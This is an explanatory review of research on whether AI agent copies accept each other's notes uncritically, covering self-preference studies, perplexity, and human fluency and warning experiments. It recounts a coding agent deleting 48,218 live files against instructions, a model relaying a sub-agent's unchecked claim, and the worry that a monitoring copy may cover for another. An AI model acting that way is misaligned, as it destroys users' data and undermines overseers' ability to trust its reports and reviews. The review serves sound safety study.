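# Breaking stylistic self-similarity between AI agent instances as a safeguard

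## What does it mean to break stylistic self-similarity between copies of a model?

Developers increasingly run language models in teams, often made up of copies of a single model. The copies read each other's notes, plans and code, so each one often reads text that closely resembles what it would have written itself. This resemblance is called stylistic self-similarity. Breaking it means changing the text, or how it reaches the reader, in the hope that a copy will examine it as critically as it would the same content from a stranger. The idea borrows from psychology, where researchers gave people warnings and hard-to-read text to make them more careful.

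Suppose a coding agent, meaning a language model that can run commands on a computer, has been repairing a program. Before finishing, it leaves a mistaken note in a shared folder for other agents: "The old test folder holds only copies. Deleting it is safe." An hour later, another copy of the same model takes over the cleanup and reads the note. This copy, the reader, can delete the folder immediately, or it can first take about a second to list the contents and check whether anything inside links to another location.

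TechRadar's *'I broke something'* recounts an accident of this kind, based on the word of one developer whose Reddit post has since disappeared. The developer had told a coding agent to work on copies and leave the live files alone. The test folder contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but point elsewhere on the disk, in this case to the live files. The agent's cleanup followed them and deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes. That mistake involved a single agent, whereas in the example here one copy writes the reassuring sentence and another acts on it. Both cases fit a warning in OpenAI's safety documentation for its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex that an instruction as plain as "clean the folder" can mask commands that destroy data.

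### Instances and shared workspaces

An instance is one running copy of a model. All instances of a model have the same weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds, but each has its own context of instructions, messages and command outputs. The instance that wrote the note may have opened six folders before it reached its conclusion, while the instance reading the note has only the conclusion in its context.

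Such teams already do serious work. Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, describes 16 instances of Anthropic's Claude working on one codebase. Each session began in a fresh container with no context, so Carlini told the agents to keep extensive progress files for later sessions. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reports on 1,000 agents that wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and log finished work. The system in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (2026) explicitly requires agents to rely on such notes. They post findings to a log that nobody can edit afterwards, with fields for scope and evidence, and reuse applicable evidence from their peers instead of redoing the work.

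Accepting a note is therefore often right, because an agent that rechecked everything would lose most of the gain from dividing the work. Acceptance is uncritical only when the reader believes, approves or acts on a text without the checks it would apply to the same content from elsewhere. If the reader would also skip the listing for a note from a human colleague, it is careless in general, and its similarity to the writer doesn't explain why it skipped the check.

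A copy can reject information it finds. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave four instances of one model a shared store that did not show who wrote each entry. In one run, two instances saved different results under the same name, and the later entry replaced the earlier one. The instance that had saved 52 looked again, found 77, noted that "the cached 77 is incorrect" and submitted 52. It could reject the 77 because its own task contained everything needed to work out the answer. Each of the remaining two instances needed a number that only the other could compute, and took it from the store. The reader of the deletion note falls between these cases because it does not know the answer but could easily find out.

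### Why the error needs no bad intent

In the example, the writer generalised from some of the files and the reader took a confident sentence at face value. This can happen without either agent planning it. *Preventing Error Propagation in Multi-Agent AI through Runtime Monitoring* (2026) describes the same pattern, in which one agent answers confidently from incomplete evidence and another accepts the answer after a superficial check. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that agents built on the same model tend to share blind spots, which makes them less able to correct an erroneous input.

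*Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a commentator's summary of the safety report that Anthropic published with its model Claude Mythos 5, describes a small real case. While investigating a faulty software release, the model blamed the release for an alert that had fired three and a half minutes before the release went out. When questioned, it admitted that it had relayed a sub-agent's claim without the most basic check of cause and effect.

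Adding more readers does not automatically help, because they may all rely on the same assumption. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes two agents that examined a suspicious email and correctly concluded that it was fraudulent. Both trusted a Discord account that the attacker claimed to have taken over. If the account had really been compromised, their agreement would have provided no assurance. Nor would a third copy's approval of the deletion note, if it made the same assumption about test folders.

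Safety researchers have long worried about deliberate collusion, in which a model asked to monitor another copy covers for it to further a shared hidden aim. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) argues that failures with similar consequences can arise in models that are very unlikely to be scheming. If so, a model with no hidden aims could still be an unreliable reviewer of its own work.

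### Self-preference and self-recognition

Most of the relevant research concerns judging. A model receives a question and two answers, one of them its own, and picks the better. Self-preference is the tendency to favour its own output over output from other sources. That can be perfectly reasonable, since a strong model's answer often is the better one, so Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, use questions with known answers to separate legitimate from harmful self-preference. Harmful self-preference occurs when the model favours its own output although that output is objectively worse. For a judge and one competitor, they look only at questions where exactly one of the two answers is correct and compute

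$$\text{harmful self-preference} = \frac{\text{cases where the judge picks its own answer and the competitor is right}}{\text{cases where the competitor is right}}$$

and then average over competitors. If the competitor alone is right on 50 questions and the judge still picks its own answer on 30 of them, the value is 0.6. Because judges can also favour whichever answer comes first, Chen and colleagues put each pair to the judge twice with the order swapped, and count two contradictory verdicts as a tie.

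The deletion note differs from this set-up in two ways. First, the reader is judging a note written by a copy of itself. Chen and colleagues mention a broader definition that would cover this, a tendency to favour outputs similar to one's own, but they study the tendency to favour one's own outputs. Second, the reader is deciding whether to check a single note, not choosing between two. A bias in choosing between two answers may carry over to that decision, but that needs evidence.

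Self-recognition is a model's ability to tell its own output from that of others. Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, measure it by showing a model two answers and asking which one it wrote. They build on the hypothesis of Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) that models favour their own answers partly because they can recognise them. This recognition does not require self-awareness, since a habit of word choice may be enough of a cue. It also does not reliably distinguish an instance from its copies. One agent in *Agents of Chaos* read its own earlier messages in a shared channel, thought a second instance of itself had written them, and began posting source code to compare with that supposed instance.

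### Perplexity

The likeness between a text and a model's own habits has a rough numerical measure. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Perplexity measures how surprising a whole text is to the model. For a text of $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$,

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

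where $p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$ is the probability the model gave to token $i$ after seeing the tokens before it, along with anything else in its context.

If a model gives the three tokens "safe to delete" the invented probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64. The formula takes the cube root of the inverse of that product, so the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. This means that on average the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. If "erase" replaces "delete" and the model gives it a probability of only 1/64, the product falls to 1/512 and the perplexity doubles to 8, even though the advice is the same.

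A text has low perplexity for a model when the model assigns it high probability, which is the closest a model has to easy reading. A model's own text tends to have low perplexity because the model wrote it by picking tokens it found probable. The text will usually have low perplexity for a copy with the same weights too, but the copy lacks the writer's context, so it may find a file name the writer had just seen improbable. Khullar and colleagues credit Wataoka and colleagues (2024) with tracing self-preference to this kind of familiarity. Perplexity isn't directly connected to truth, though. A model that hasn't looked inside a folder gives "safe to delete" the same score whether or not the folder contains junctions.

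### Three reasons to accept the note

The reader may accept the note because it is phrased the way the reader would have phrased it, and the reader treats predictable phrasing or a familiar style as a sign of quality.

The reader may also share the writer's belief, meaning a stable tendency to treat a claim as true. If training left the model with the assumption that test folders hold disposable copies, both instances have it, and the reader would agree with the note whatever its style. Mahbub and Feng make shared style and shared belief conflict by swapping explanations. They attach the competitor's reasoning to the answer the judge had chosen, and the judge's reasoning to the competitor's answer. The judge must then choose between an answer it agrees with, explained in the competitor's words, and an answer it rejects, explained in its own.

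Another factor is the text's position in the conversation. Chat models receive a conversation as a series of turns, some marked as the user's and some as the model's own. Khullar and colleagues have a model rate the same code either in a user's turn of a new conversation or as something the model has just produced, so neither style nor content can account for a difference in the rating. They compare this implied authorship with an explicit statement such as "you wrote this". In the running example, the note would normally arrive as the contents of a file, outside the reader's own turns. But if the developer saves the writer's conversation and has the reader continue it, the reassuring sentence appears as something the reader has already said.

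### Four measures and what they change

A paraphraser is a model that rewords a text before another model reads it. It might turn the note into "The former test directory has duplicates only, so removing it is fine." In the lightest version that Mahbub and Feng try, a model outside the pool of judges chooses two words' synonyms, which replace the originals. For code, they change the idiom and run tests to confirm that the output stays the same. Notes between agents need similar care, because the paraphraser must keep paths and commands exactly as written.

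In style randomisation, the developer makes instances write differently by giving them different instructions about tone and format, or different sampling settings, which control how readily a model picks less likely words. Further training could have the same effect, although instances with different weights are not copies in the strict sense.

Labels and warnings change a note's framing without changing its wording. For example, the line "Another agent wrote this note and nobody has checked it" might appear above the note. Moving the note into a fresh context, as material to examine, also changes only the framing.

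How much it helps to use a different model as the reviewer depends on error correlation, the degree to which the two models fail on the same cases. If both models assume that test folders hold only copies, switching does not help with this note.

| Measure | Familiar style | Shared belief | Own earlier turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Yes, directly | Only if odd wording prompts a check | No, while the text keeps its place |
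| Style randomisation | Yes, if the reader finds the new styles unfamiliar | Only if odd wording prompts a check | No |
| Label, warning or fresh context | Indirectly: the reader may discount the familiarity | Only if it prompts a check | A fresh context removes it; a label might weaken it |
| Different reviewer | Yes, unless the two models write alike | Yes, as far as their errors differ | Yes, unless the reviewer inherits the conversation |

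The entries about prompting a check describe a different mechanism from the rest. Neither a warning nor a synonym contains any information about the folder. But if either one leads the reader to list the folder's contents, the listing comes from the disk and shows the junctions, whatever the two copies assumed. A reader that doesn't list the contents still agrees with the note, even after it is reworded. Mahbub and Feng point out that removing self-preference completely would mean separating a judge's decisions from its beliefs about what is correct, which would also discard the knowledge that makes it useful.

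Using a different model as the reviewer can affect all three reasons at once, which makes the result hard to interpret. The new model usually also receives the note in a new conversation. If it catches the bad deletion, the cause may be its different training or just the new conversation. A developer can only tell which by giving the note to another copy of the original model in a new conversation.

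## Do models accept text more readily when a copy of them wrote it?

Rewording a note or varying its style makes most sense as a safeguard if a familiar style makes the reader less critical. But a model reading a single false passage is almost as likely to accept it from a different model as from a copy of itself. Two 2024 studies seemed to support the idea that familiarity matters. Both found that models can prefer their own writing, which one attributed to recognition and the other to familiarity. Later studies with better controls explain most of this preference in other ways, though some of it remains, mainly when larger models choose between two answers.

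### Recognition and familiarity

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked whether models prefer their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 each summarised news articles. The researchers then showed each model one of its own summaries next to one by another model or a person, without naming the sources. They asked which was better and, in a separate prompt, which the model had written. GPT-4 identified its own summaries 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. All three models also favoured their own work. When any two models compared their own summaries with the other's, their average confidence that their own were better added up to more than 1, which could not happen if both applied the same standard.

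To test whether self-recognition and self-preference were linked, Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 articles until the models recognised their own summaries more than 90% of the time. The better a version recognised its summaries, the more strongly it preferred them, and the relationship was roughly linear. Versions fine-tuned on unrelated properties, such as summary length, fell on the same line. The researchers note that this correlation does not prove that recognition causes the preference. They also labelled each summary with the model that had supposedly written it. On one of the two collections of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary was labelled as their own, even when the label was false. On the other collection, swapping the labels made no clear difference. Llama 2 showed no clear response to the labels on either collection.

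When the researchers showed one summary at a time, which is closer to how an agent encounters a note, the models were much worse at recognizing their own summaries. Only GPT-4 still did noticeably better than chance, and it rarely identified any summary as its own, including those it had written.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that a model may favour its own text because it finds that text predictable, even if it doesn't recognise the text as its own. They used a public collection of 33,000 conversations, each with responses from two models and a human verdict on which was better. For each of eight judges, they compared how often the judge agreed with people who preferred its response and how often it agreed with people who preferred the competitor's. People preferred GPT-4's response in 1,960 cases, and GPT-4 agreed in 1,852 of them,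 or 94.5%. They preferred the competitor's response in 278 cases, and GPT-4 agreed in 118, or 42.5%. This difference of 52 percentage points was the largest of the eight. Three weaker models undervalued their own responses, agreeing more often with people who preferred the competitor's.

The researchers then grouped pairs of responses by the difference in their perplexity, which measures how poorly the judge predicts a text. Most of the six judges preferred the more predictable response, and four did so more strongly than people did. For all but two weak models, the pattern looked the same whether or not the judge had written one of the responses. If judges favor text because it is predictable, a copy's text benefits, but so does any sufficiently predictable text from another model.

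Wataoka and colleagues could not obtain perplexities for GPT-4, the judge with the largest bias, although they found the same pattern in later Llama models. They also compared existing responses without altering any, so some other property that tends to accompany low perplexity, such as plain organisation, could explain the pattern.

In both studies, the judge model is shown its earlier output in a new prompt, with no record of having written it. A copy reading another instance's notes is in the same position, so the results apply to such notes more directly than the word "self" suggests. However, a copy in a team may also lack the context the writer had.

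### When the judge's own answer is better

Neither study could fully separate a model's bias toward its own text from a difference in taste. In one of Wataoka and colleagues' examples, a user asks for a list of blue items. GPT-4's response first explains that it cannot see physical objects, while GPT-3.5's starts with the list. People preferred the direct list and GPT-4 chose its own response, but there is no objective answer to which is better.

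Chen and colleagues avoided this problem. Their measure of harmful self-preference counts only questions where exactly one of the two answers is correct. They tested eleven judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families against the same seven competitors. The tasks were mathematics problems (MATH500), multiple-choice questions on factual knowledge (MMLU) and short programs (MBPP+).

Models that solved more problems also chose their own answers more often, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.82 on the three tasks. Most of this preference was justified. Suppose a judge answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, its competitor answers 50 correctly, and their errors are independent. The judge alone is then right on 45 questions and the competitor alone on 5. If the judge always picked the correct answer, it would choose its own in 45 of those 50 cases, a 90% self-preference without any bias. In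 the actual MATH500 results, when only one side had answered correctly and Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer, that answer was correct 96.6% of the time.

The results differ on questions that the judge got wrong. When only the competitor was right, Qwen2.5-72B still chose its own answer in 86% of cases on MATH500 and 73% on MMLU, compared with 55% and 52% overall. Stronger judges gave fewer wrong answers, but they generally chose those answers over the competitor's correct ones at a higher rate than weaker judges did, especially on these two tasks. Chen and colleagues interpret this as overconfidence that grows with capability.

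They also varied how much the judge reasoned before its verdict. Harmful self-preference was highest when the judge answered immediately, lower when it reasoned step by step, and lowest in models specially trained for long reasoning. The reduction was larger in mathematics and code than in factual knowledge, where reasoning may help less if the model has a fact wrong. Because the long-reasoning judges had additional training, that comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning length.

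### A control for hard questions

A judge that cannot solve a problem may also be unable to recognise the right solution. It could then choose a wrong answer regardless of who wrote it, and a test in which the wrong answer is always the judge's own would count this as self-preference. This matters most for strong models, because their few remaining errors tend to be on hard questions.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, built a control for this, which they call an evaluator-quality baseline. They take a question that the judge answered wrongly and a competitor answered correctly, and record the probability that the judge votes for its own answer. Next they replace the judge's answer with a wrong answer from a third model, keep the same correct answer beside it, and ask again. For each question they compute

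$$\text{excess} = P(\text{votes for its own wrong answer}) - P(\text{votes for another model's wrong answer})$$

Qwen2.5-72B, for example, voted for its own wrong answers on MATH500 with an average probability of 54.1%. This was 20.0 percentage points higher on average than for other models' wrong answers, which implies a probability of about 34% for those. Nearly two thirds of its apparent self-preference was therefore a general failure to spot wrong answers. These figures are average probabilities, whereas Chen and colleagues counted verdicts, so the two sets of percentages are not directly comparable.

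Across the eleven judges on MATH500, the measured preference fell by an average of 98.76%. This average can mislead because it combines judges that still showed a preference with seven whose values, according to the results table, fell below zero. Qwen2.5-72B's preference stayed at 20 points, though it was measured on only 20 examples.

On MMLU, seven of the eleven judges kept an excess too large to attribute to chance. The largest models kept the most, 19.3 points for Qwen2.5-72B and 23.3 for Llama-3.3-70B. Most of the original effect still disappeared on MMLU. The average of the table's values across judges fell from about 49 points to 7, compared with a fall from about 39 to 2 on MATH500. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that later training may lead models to favor certain persuasive styles, which then influences even multiple-choice questions, but they did not test that explanation.

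The excess on MMLU could also arise because the judge agrees with the answer itself. A judge that believes the answer is B may favour its own wrong B over another model's wrong C for that reason alone. The researchers therefore repeated their analysis using only replacement answers that made the same mistake as the judge. The results were similar but noisier, which suggests that agreement with the answer does not account for the whole excess.

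The control also removed somewhat less of the effect on open-ended tasks, which resemble notes between agents more than mathematics problems do. For these tasks, Roytburg and colleagues used data from *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which compares a judge's scores for its own responses with verdicts from models whose responses were not being judged. The control reduced self-preference by 79% on instruction following and by 68% on truthfulness. The outside models' verdicts stand in for known answers, so any bias those models share affects the result.

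Across all the experiments that Roytburg and colleagues repeated, 89.6% of the measured self-preference disappeared. Panickssery and colleagues' results on news summaries held up worst. When GPT-5 judged which summary was better, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were 18 to 23 points less likely to vote for their own inferior summaries than for other models' inferior summaries. This weakens the evidence for self-preference in ordinary models, which the link between recognition and preference was supposed to explain, but it does not refute that link in the specially trained versions.

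The control also weakens the case for longer reasoning. Asking judges to reason step by step lowered the excess for some models but tended to raise it for Qwen models and on MMLU. Roytburg and colleagues used ordinary models for this test, so it is still unknown how the specialised reasoning models would do.

### Believing a single false passage

In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) studied a situation closer to that of the agent reading the deletion note. They gave a model questions, each with a false passage presented as extra information, and measured how much its accuracy fell compared with when it saw the questions alone. The model received no hint that the passages might be wrong. The 1,142 questions covered factual knowledge (the CWQ dataset), commonsense reasoning (WinoGrande) and moral judgement (ETHICS).

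The models readily accepted what they read. A false passage about the question lowered accuracy by 0.12 to 0.43, on a scale where 1 means every answer is correct. Passages that were off topic or had no content usually lowered it by at most 0.06. Rhetorical style had only a modest effect. Rewriting the false claim as a rumour, a hoax or propaganda changed the odds of an error by no more than about a third. The study also tests a warning sentence and a verifying agent as remedies.

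Llama-3.3 wrote the passages for the main experiments. To check for a same-model effect, the researchers had GLM-4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, two more models with public weights, write passages too. Each of the three models then read all three sets. The table shows the loss of accuracy on the CWQ questions, with same-model pairs in bold and averages added.

| Reader | Written by Llama-3.3 | Written by GLM-4.7 | Written by GPT-OSS | Row average |
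|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 | **0.126** | 0.154 | 0.194 | 0.158 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.157 | **0.246** | 0.260 | 0.221 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.121 | 0.223 | **0.262** | 0.202 |
| Column average | 0.135 | 0.208 | 0.239 | 0.194 |

GPT-OSS lost the most accuracy on its own passages, which looks like the expected effect. But GLM-4.7 lost almost exactly as much on them, so the passages themselves were unusually misleading. Llama-3.3 lost the least on its own passages, and those passages were also the least harmful to the other two readers. A fair comparison has to allow for how gullible each reader is in general and how misleading each writer's passages are in general:

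$$\text{same-model excess} = \text{cell} - \text{row average} - \text{column average} + \text{overall average}$$

For GPT-OSS, this gives 0.262 − 0.202 − 0.239 + 0.194 = 0.015. The same calculation gives 0.011 for GLM-4.7 and 0.027 for Llama-3.3. The models therefore gave about one to three fewer correct answers per hundred questions when a copy of them had written the false passage.

The subtraction slightly understates the effect, because each same-model cell also raises the averages it is compared with. Comparing the average of the three bold cells (0.211) with the average of the other six (0.185) avoids this problem and gives a difference of about 0.026. The same comparison gives 0.026 on the commonsense questions and 0.001 on moral judgement. Each cell has a margin of error of roughly 0.05, so no single cell can establish differences of this size.

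Pooling all three tasks gives a more precise estimate. In Becker and colleagues' statistical model, the odds of a correct answer were 8% lower when reader and writer were the same model, with a plausible range of 3% to 13%. Almost all of this effect came from Llama-3.3. In separate estimates for each model, the odds were 25% lower for Llama-3.3 on its own passages, and the other two models showed no clear effect. A reduction of that size would lower a reader's accuracy from 50% to about 43%, which would matter in practice.

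Llama-3.3's own wording does not seem to be the reason. Becker and colleagues had GPT-OSS paraphrase the Llama-3.3 passages before Llama-3.3 read them. If familiar wording had made the passages convincing, the paraphrases should have done less damage. They did slightly more on all three tasks:

| Task | Loss on original passages | Loss after paraphrase by GPT-OSS |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge (CWQ) | 0.126 | 0.168 |
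| Moral judgement (ETHICS) | 0.269 | 0.282 |
| Commonsense (WinoGrande) | 0.168 | 0.183 |

The paraphrases were about as long as the originals and named the wrong answer equally often. The differences are within the margin of error, so they do not show that paraphrasing makes matters worse. The researchers think GPT-OSS writes more persuasively for every reader. The control covers only one reader and one paraphraser, but it tests the model with the strongest same-model effect, where a preference for familiar wording was most likely to show up.

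Llama-3.3 might instead generate falsehoods that it would also rate as plausible. That effect would come from the content, so a faithful paraphrase would preserve it. The experiment does not test this.

Two features of the passages weaken any conclusion drawn from the small numbers. First, on the CWQ questions, two checking models agreed for only 27% of the main set's passages that the text both contradicted the right answer and supported the intended wrong one. Ineffective passages reduce any measured difference between writers. Second, the three writers' sets differed in length and in how openly they gave the wrong answer. Averaging corrects for such differences when they affect all readers equally, but not when they affect some readers more than others.

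### From choosing an answer to trusting a note

The judging experiments find a remaining preference in some larger models, while the experiment with false passages finds almost none. This may be partly because the judges had to choose between two answers. When a judge is nearly undecided, a slight preference for its own style determines its choice, but the same preference may be too weak to stop an agent from listing a folder before deleting it. Panickssery and colleagues' ratings of single summaries give this explanation some support. Llama 2 gave similar scores to every source, although GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 still showed signs of favouring their own work.

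A more important difference is whether the writer believed what it wrote. In the judging experiments, the model's wrong answer is an honest mistake, and a copy that works through the question is likely to make it again. Becker and colleagues instructed their writers to produce falsehoods, so the passages did not express the writers' own conclusions and often contradicted what the reader would have answered alone. The experiment is therefore a good test of whether models accept text more readily when its style is familiar, but a poor one of whether shared beliefs have that effect.

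The deletion note stands alone like the false passage, but it records its writer's honest conclusion, as the judge's wrong answer does. Becker and colleagues' table shows almost no effect, which is therefore evidence against the idea that a copy's phrasing makes the note convincing. It is not evidence against the possibility that both copies assume test folders hold only duplicates.

Becker and colleagues also ran debates in which all three participants were instances of the same model and only one had read a false passage. After the first round, a copy that disagreed with the misinformed copy switched to the misinformed copy's answer in 10% to 32% of cases, depending on the model and task. Copies were no more likely to switch to that answer than to the answer of a dissenting copy that had not read the passage. The misinformed copy persuaded 24% to 62% of those who disagreed when it spoke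 last, and at most 17% when it spoke first. Copies evidently do not adopt each other's claims automatically. But the researchers did not mix models within a debate, so the figures cannot show whether a different model would have been more or less convincing.

In *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025), models argued with one another while playing assigned characters, and persuasion was weakest when the two characters had nothing in common. This similarity was in the characters' backgrounds, not the models' weights. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) had many models try to persuade a single small model, Llama-3.1-8B. Larger models were more persuasive, so a test of whether similarity matters would have to compare a copy with a different model of equal persuasive skill.

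*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) reports, in its review of earlier work, that larger models and reasoning models are harder to persuade. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that stronger judges more often stand by their own wrong answers. Holding to its own conclusions gives a model some protection against a different model's mistakes, but much less against a copy's mistake if it would have reached the same wrong conclusion itself.

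## What do disfluency and warnings do to human judgement?

Hard-to-read text does not appear to make people reason better. The experiment that made the idea famous had 40 participants, and its effect disappeared when researchers pooled it with 16 attempts to repeat it. The evidence for warnings is stronger. They can make people less likely to believe a claim because they have encountered it before, but they seldom remove the effect entirely, and in one careful set of experiments they made people doubt true claims as much as false ones. Both measures target a habit of human judgement that the few tests on language models have not consistently found.

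### Why easy reading feels true

Processing fluency is the ease with which a person takes in information. Disfluency is difficulty caused by a text's form rather than its content, such as faint print. The usual theory is that people treat ease as a sign of truth. This is often sensible, because a statement that fits what a person already knows, or comes from a familiar source, is both easier to process and more likely to be true. But people notice the ease more readily than its cause, so they can mistake ease of any origin for evidence, as Jalbert, Schwarz and Newman (2020) explain in *Only Half of What I'll Tell You is True*. Calio, Nadarevic and Musch (2025), in *Assessing the truth effect's reliability and test–retest stability*, cite a 1999 experiment by Reber and Schwarz in which people were more likely to judge a statement true when its colour stood out clearly from the background.

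Most research uses repetition instead of colour. Researchers pick trivia claims that few people can confirm or reject from memory, such as that cycling is the first event in a triathlon. People read some of these claims, then minutes or days later rate the truth of a mixture of old and new ones. They tend to rate the repeated claims as truer, which is known as the illusory truth effect.

Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 366 measurements of this effect from 182 studies with 31,184 participants. They expressed each one as

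$$g \approx \frac{\text{mean rating of repeated claims} - \text{mean rating of new claims}}{\text{standard deviation of the ratings}}$$

with a small adjustment for sample size. A value of 0.37 means that repetition raised ratings by a little over a third of a standard deviation.

In the *Supplementary Information*, Ye and colleagues give an uncorrected average of 0.57. Small studies reported larger effects than big ones, which is what one would expect if small studies that found nothing tended to stay unpublished. The researchers therefore fitted a line relating the size of each effect to its squared standard error, a measure of imprecision:

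$$g_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \, \text{SE}_i^2 + \text{error}$$

The intercept $\beta_0$ estimates the effect that a study with no sampling error would find. It was 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44), so the correction removed about a third of the apparent effect. Many articles omitted figures needed for the calculation. When Ye and colleagues filled these gaps with more extreme values, the corrected estimate ranged from 0.35 to 0.44.

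The effect does not depend on seeing the same words twice. Repeating a claim's meaning in different words produced an effect of 0.63, compared with 0.36 for exact repetition. Only 16 measurements used different words, and the difference between the two figures is not statistically reliable, but nothing suggests that rewording weakens the effect. One explanation is that familiar ideas are easier to process even in new words. Another, called referential theory, is that repetition strengthens the links between a claim's concepts in memory, which makes the claim seem more coherent. In both accounts, a good part of the familiarity comes from the content. Someone who had already read that old test folders hold only copies would find a paraphrase of the claim familiar too.

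### Hard-to-read fonts

If ease makes people accept a claim, difficulty might make them think more carefully about it. Alter, Oppenheimer and colleagues tested this in 2007 with the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short math problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10.

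Alter and colleagues gave the test to 40 Princeton students. Half read it in normal black print and half in small, pale grey italics. The clear-print group solved an average of 1.90 of the three problems, and the faint-print group solved 2.45. The researchers proposed that readers mistook the difficulty of the print for difficulty in the problems and so thought harder. The result appeared in more than 130 academic articles and at least three bestsellers.

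Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015), in *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, pooled the original study with 16 replications, 13 of them their own. The 7,367 participants solved an average of 1.43 problems in normal print and 1.42 in hard-to-read print. The confidence interval for the effect of hard-to-read print runs from 0.06 fewer problems solved to 0.05 more, which rules out an effect of practical size. Of the 17 studies, only the original found a significant benefit.

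Meyer and colleagues also found that the original result came from just one of the three problems, about machines making widgets. Of the 20 students with faint print, 16 solved it, compared with 4 of the 20 with clear print. In a separate sample of 300 Princeton students, half solved it. The students with clear print had apparently done unusually badly by chance, which made the faint print look helpful.

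Alter and colleagues replied that disfluency might help only able people, since extra thought is useless to someone who cannot solve the problem. Meyer and colleagues looked for this in several ways, including intelligence tests and university entrance scores, and found no sign of it. In one check, used in two of the studies, they told participants afterwards that the tempting answers were wrong and let them try again. With that hint, 2,145 people solved all three problems, so they had the ability and needed only a reason to doubt their first answer. Yet before the hint, they averaged 2.46 with normal print and 2.45 with hard-to-read print.

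People took about 53 seconds with difficult print, up from 50 with easier print. The extra time may simply have gone into deciphering the letters. One of the replications measured participants' pupils, which tend to widen during mental effort, and found no difference in size between the fonts. Another found that people were just as confident in their answers with either font.

Another experiment tests something closer to uncritical acceptance. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, overlooking that the story is about Noah. Song and Schwarz reported in 2008 that people did better on such questions in a hard-to-read font. Meyer and Frederick asked the Moses question to 539 people waiting for a firework display in Boston. "Two" was the answer from 69% of people with normal print and 66% with hard-to-read print, a difference that chance could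 easily produce.

Song and Schwarz had told their participants to watch for badly formed questions, but Meyer and Frederick had not, so this was not an exact replication. Difficult print may still help readers who are already looking for errors. If so, it could supplement a warning but not replace one.

The record on other tasks is similar. Of five attempts to replicate a benefit for logical arguments, one succeeded. In about 12,400 simulated bets on American football, hard-to-read print lowered the share of people who backed the favourite from 61.5% to 60.0%, and this shift depended on how the researchers phrased the question. Disfluent fonts may improve memory, and Meyer and colleagues judge the evidence for this favourable on balance. But better memory is a doubtful gain for a safeguard, since readers may also remember false statements better.

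### Warnings before reading and warnings at judgement

Jalbert and colleagues ran three experiments comparing warnings given before people first read claims with warnings given later, when people judged them. Participants read 36 trivia claims, half true and half false, for five seconds each. They rated those claims and 36 new ones three to six days later in the first experiment and twenty minutes later in the others. The warning was a single remark that half (or, for some participants in the third experiment, "some") of the claims were false. The table shows how many claims people placed on the "true" side of the scale.

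| Experiment | When the warning came | New claims judged true | Repeated claims judged true | Increase with repetition (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (220 people) | Never | 51.2% | 70.1% | 18.9 |
| 1 | Before reading | 51.3% | 60.2% | 8.9 |
| 2 (282 people) | Never | 47.9% | 78.5% | 30.6 |
| 2 | Only before judging | 45.9% | 80.4% | 34.5 |
| 2 | Before reading and before judging | 52.9% | 65.1% | 12.2 |
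| 3 (404 people) | Only before judging | 48.9% | 75.9% | 27.0 |
| 3 | Before reading and before judging | 50.3% | 61.0% | 10.7 |

A warning before reading cut the effect of repetition by more than half in every experiment, and in the first it still worked days later. Pooled over the experiments, the effect was 0.68 standard deviations for people warned before reading, 1.55 for those warned only before judging and 1.42 for those never warned. The difference between the last two is within the margin of error, so warning people only before judging had no detectable effect. All three figures are well above the 0.37 in the meta-analysis, partly because many older studies warned their participants or asked them to judge truth from the start.

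Even after the successful warning, repeated claims kept an advantage of about 9 to 12 percentage points over new ones, although readers knew that any claim might be false.

The warning also failed to make people better at telling true from false. Jalbert and colleagues measured this with a standard index of discrimination,

$$d' = z(\text{share of true claims judged true}) - z(\text{share of false claims judged true})$$

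where $z$ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 60% becomes 0.25. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person accepts 60% of true claims and 50% of false ones. This gives a $d'$ of 0.25. If a warning lowers the shares to 50% and 40%, the person believes fewer falsehoods, but $d'$ is still 0.25 because belief in true claims has fallen by just as much. The experiments found roughly this pattern. The one significant change went the wrong way: in part of the third experiment, warned people had a $d'$ of 0.07 for repeated claims, against 0.22 for people warned only before judging.

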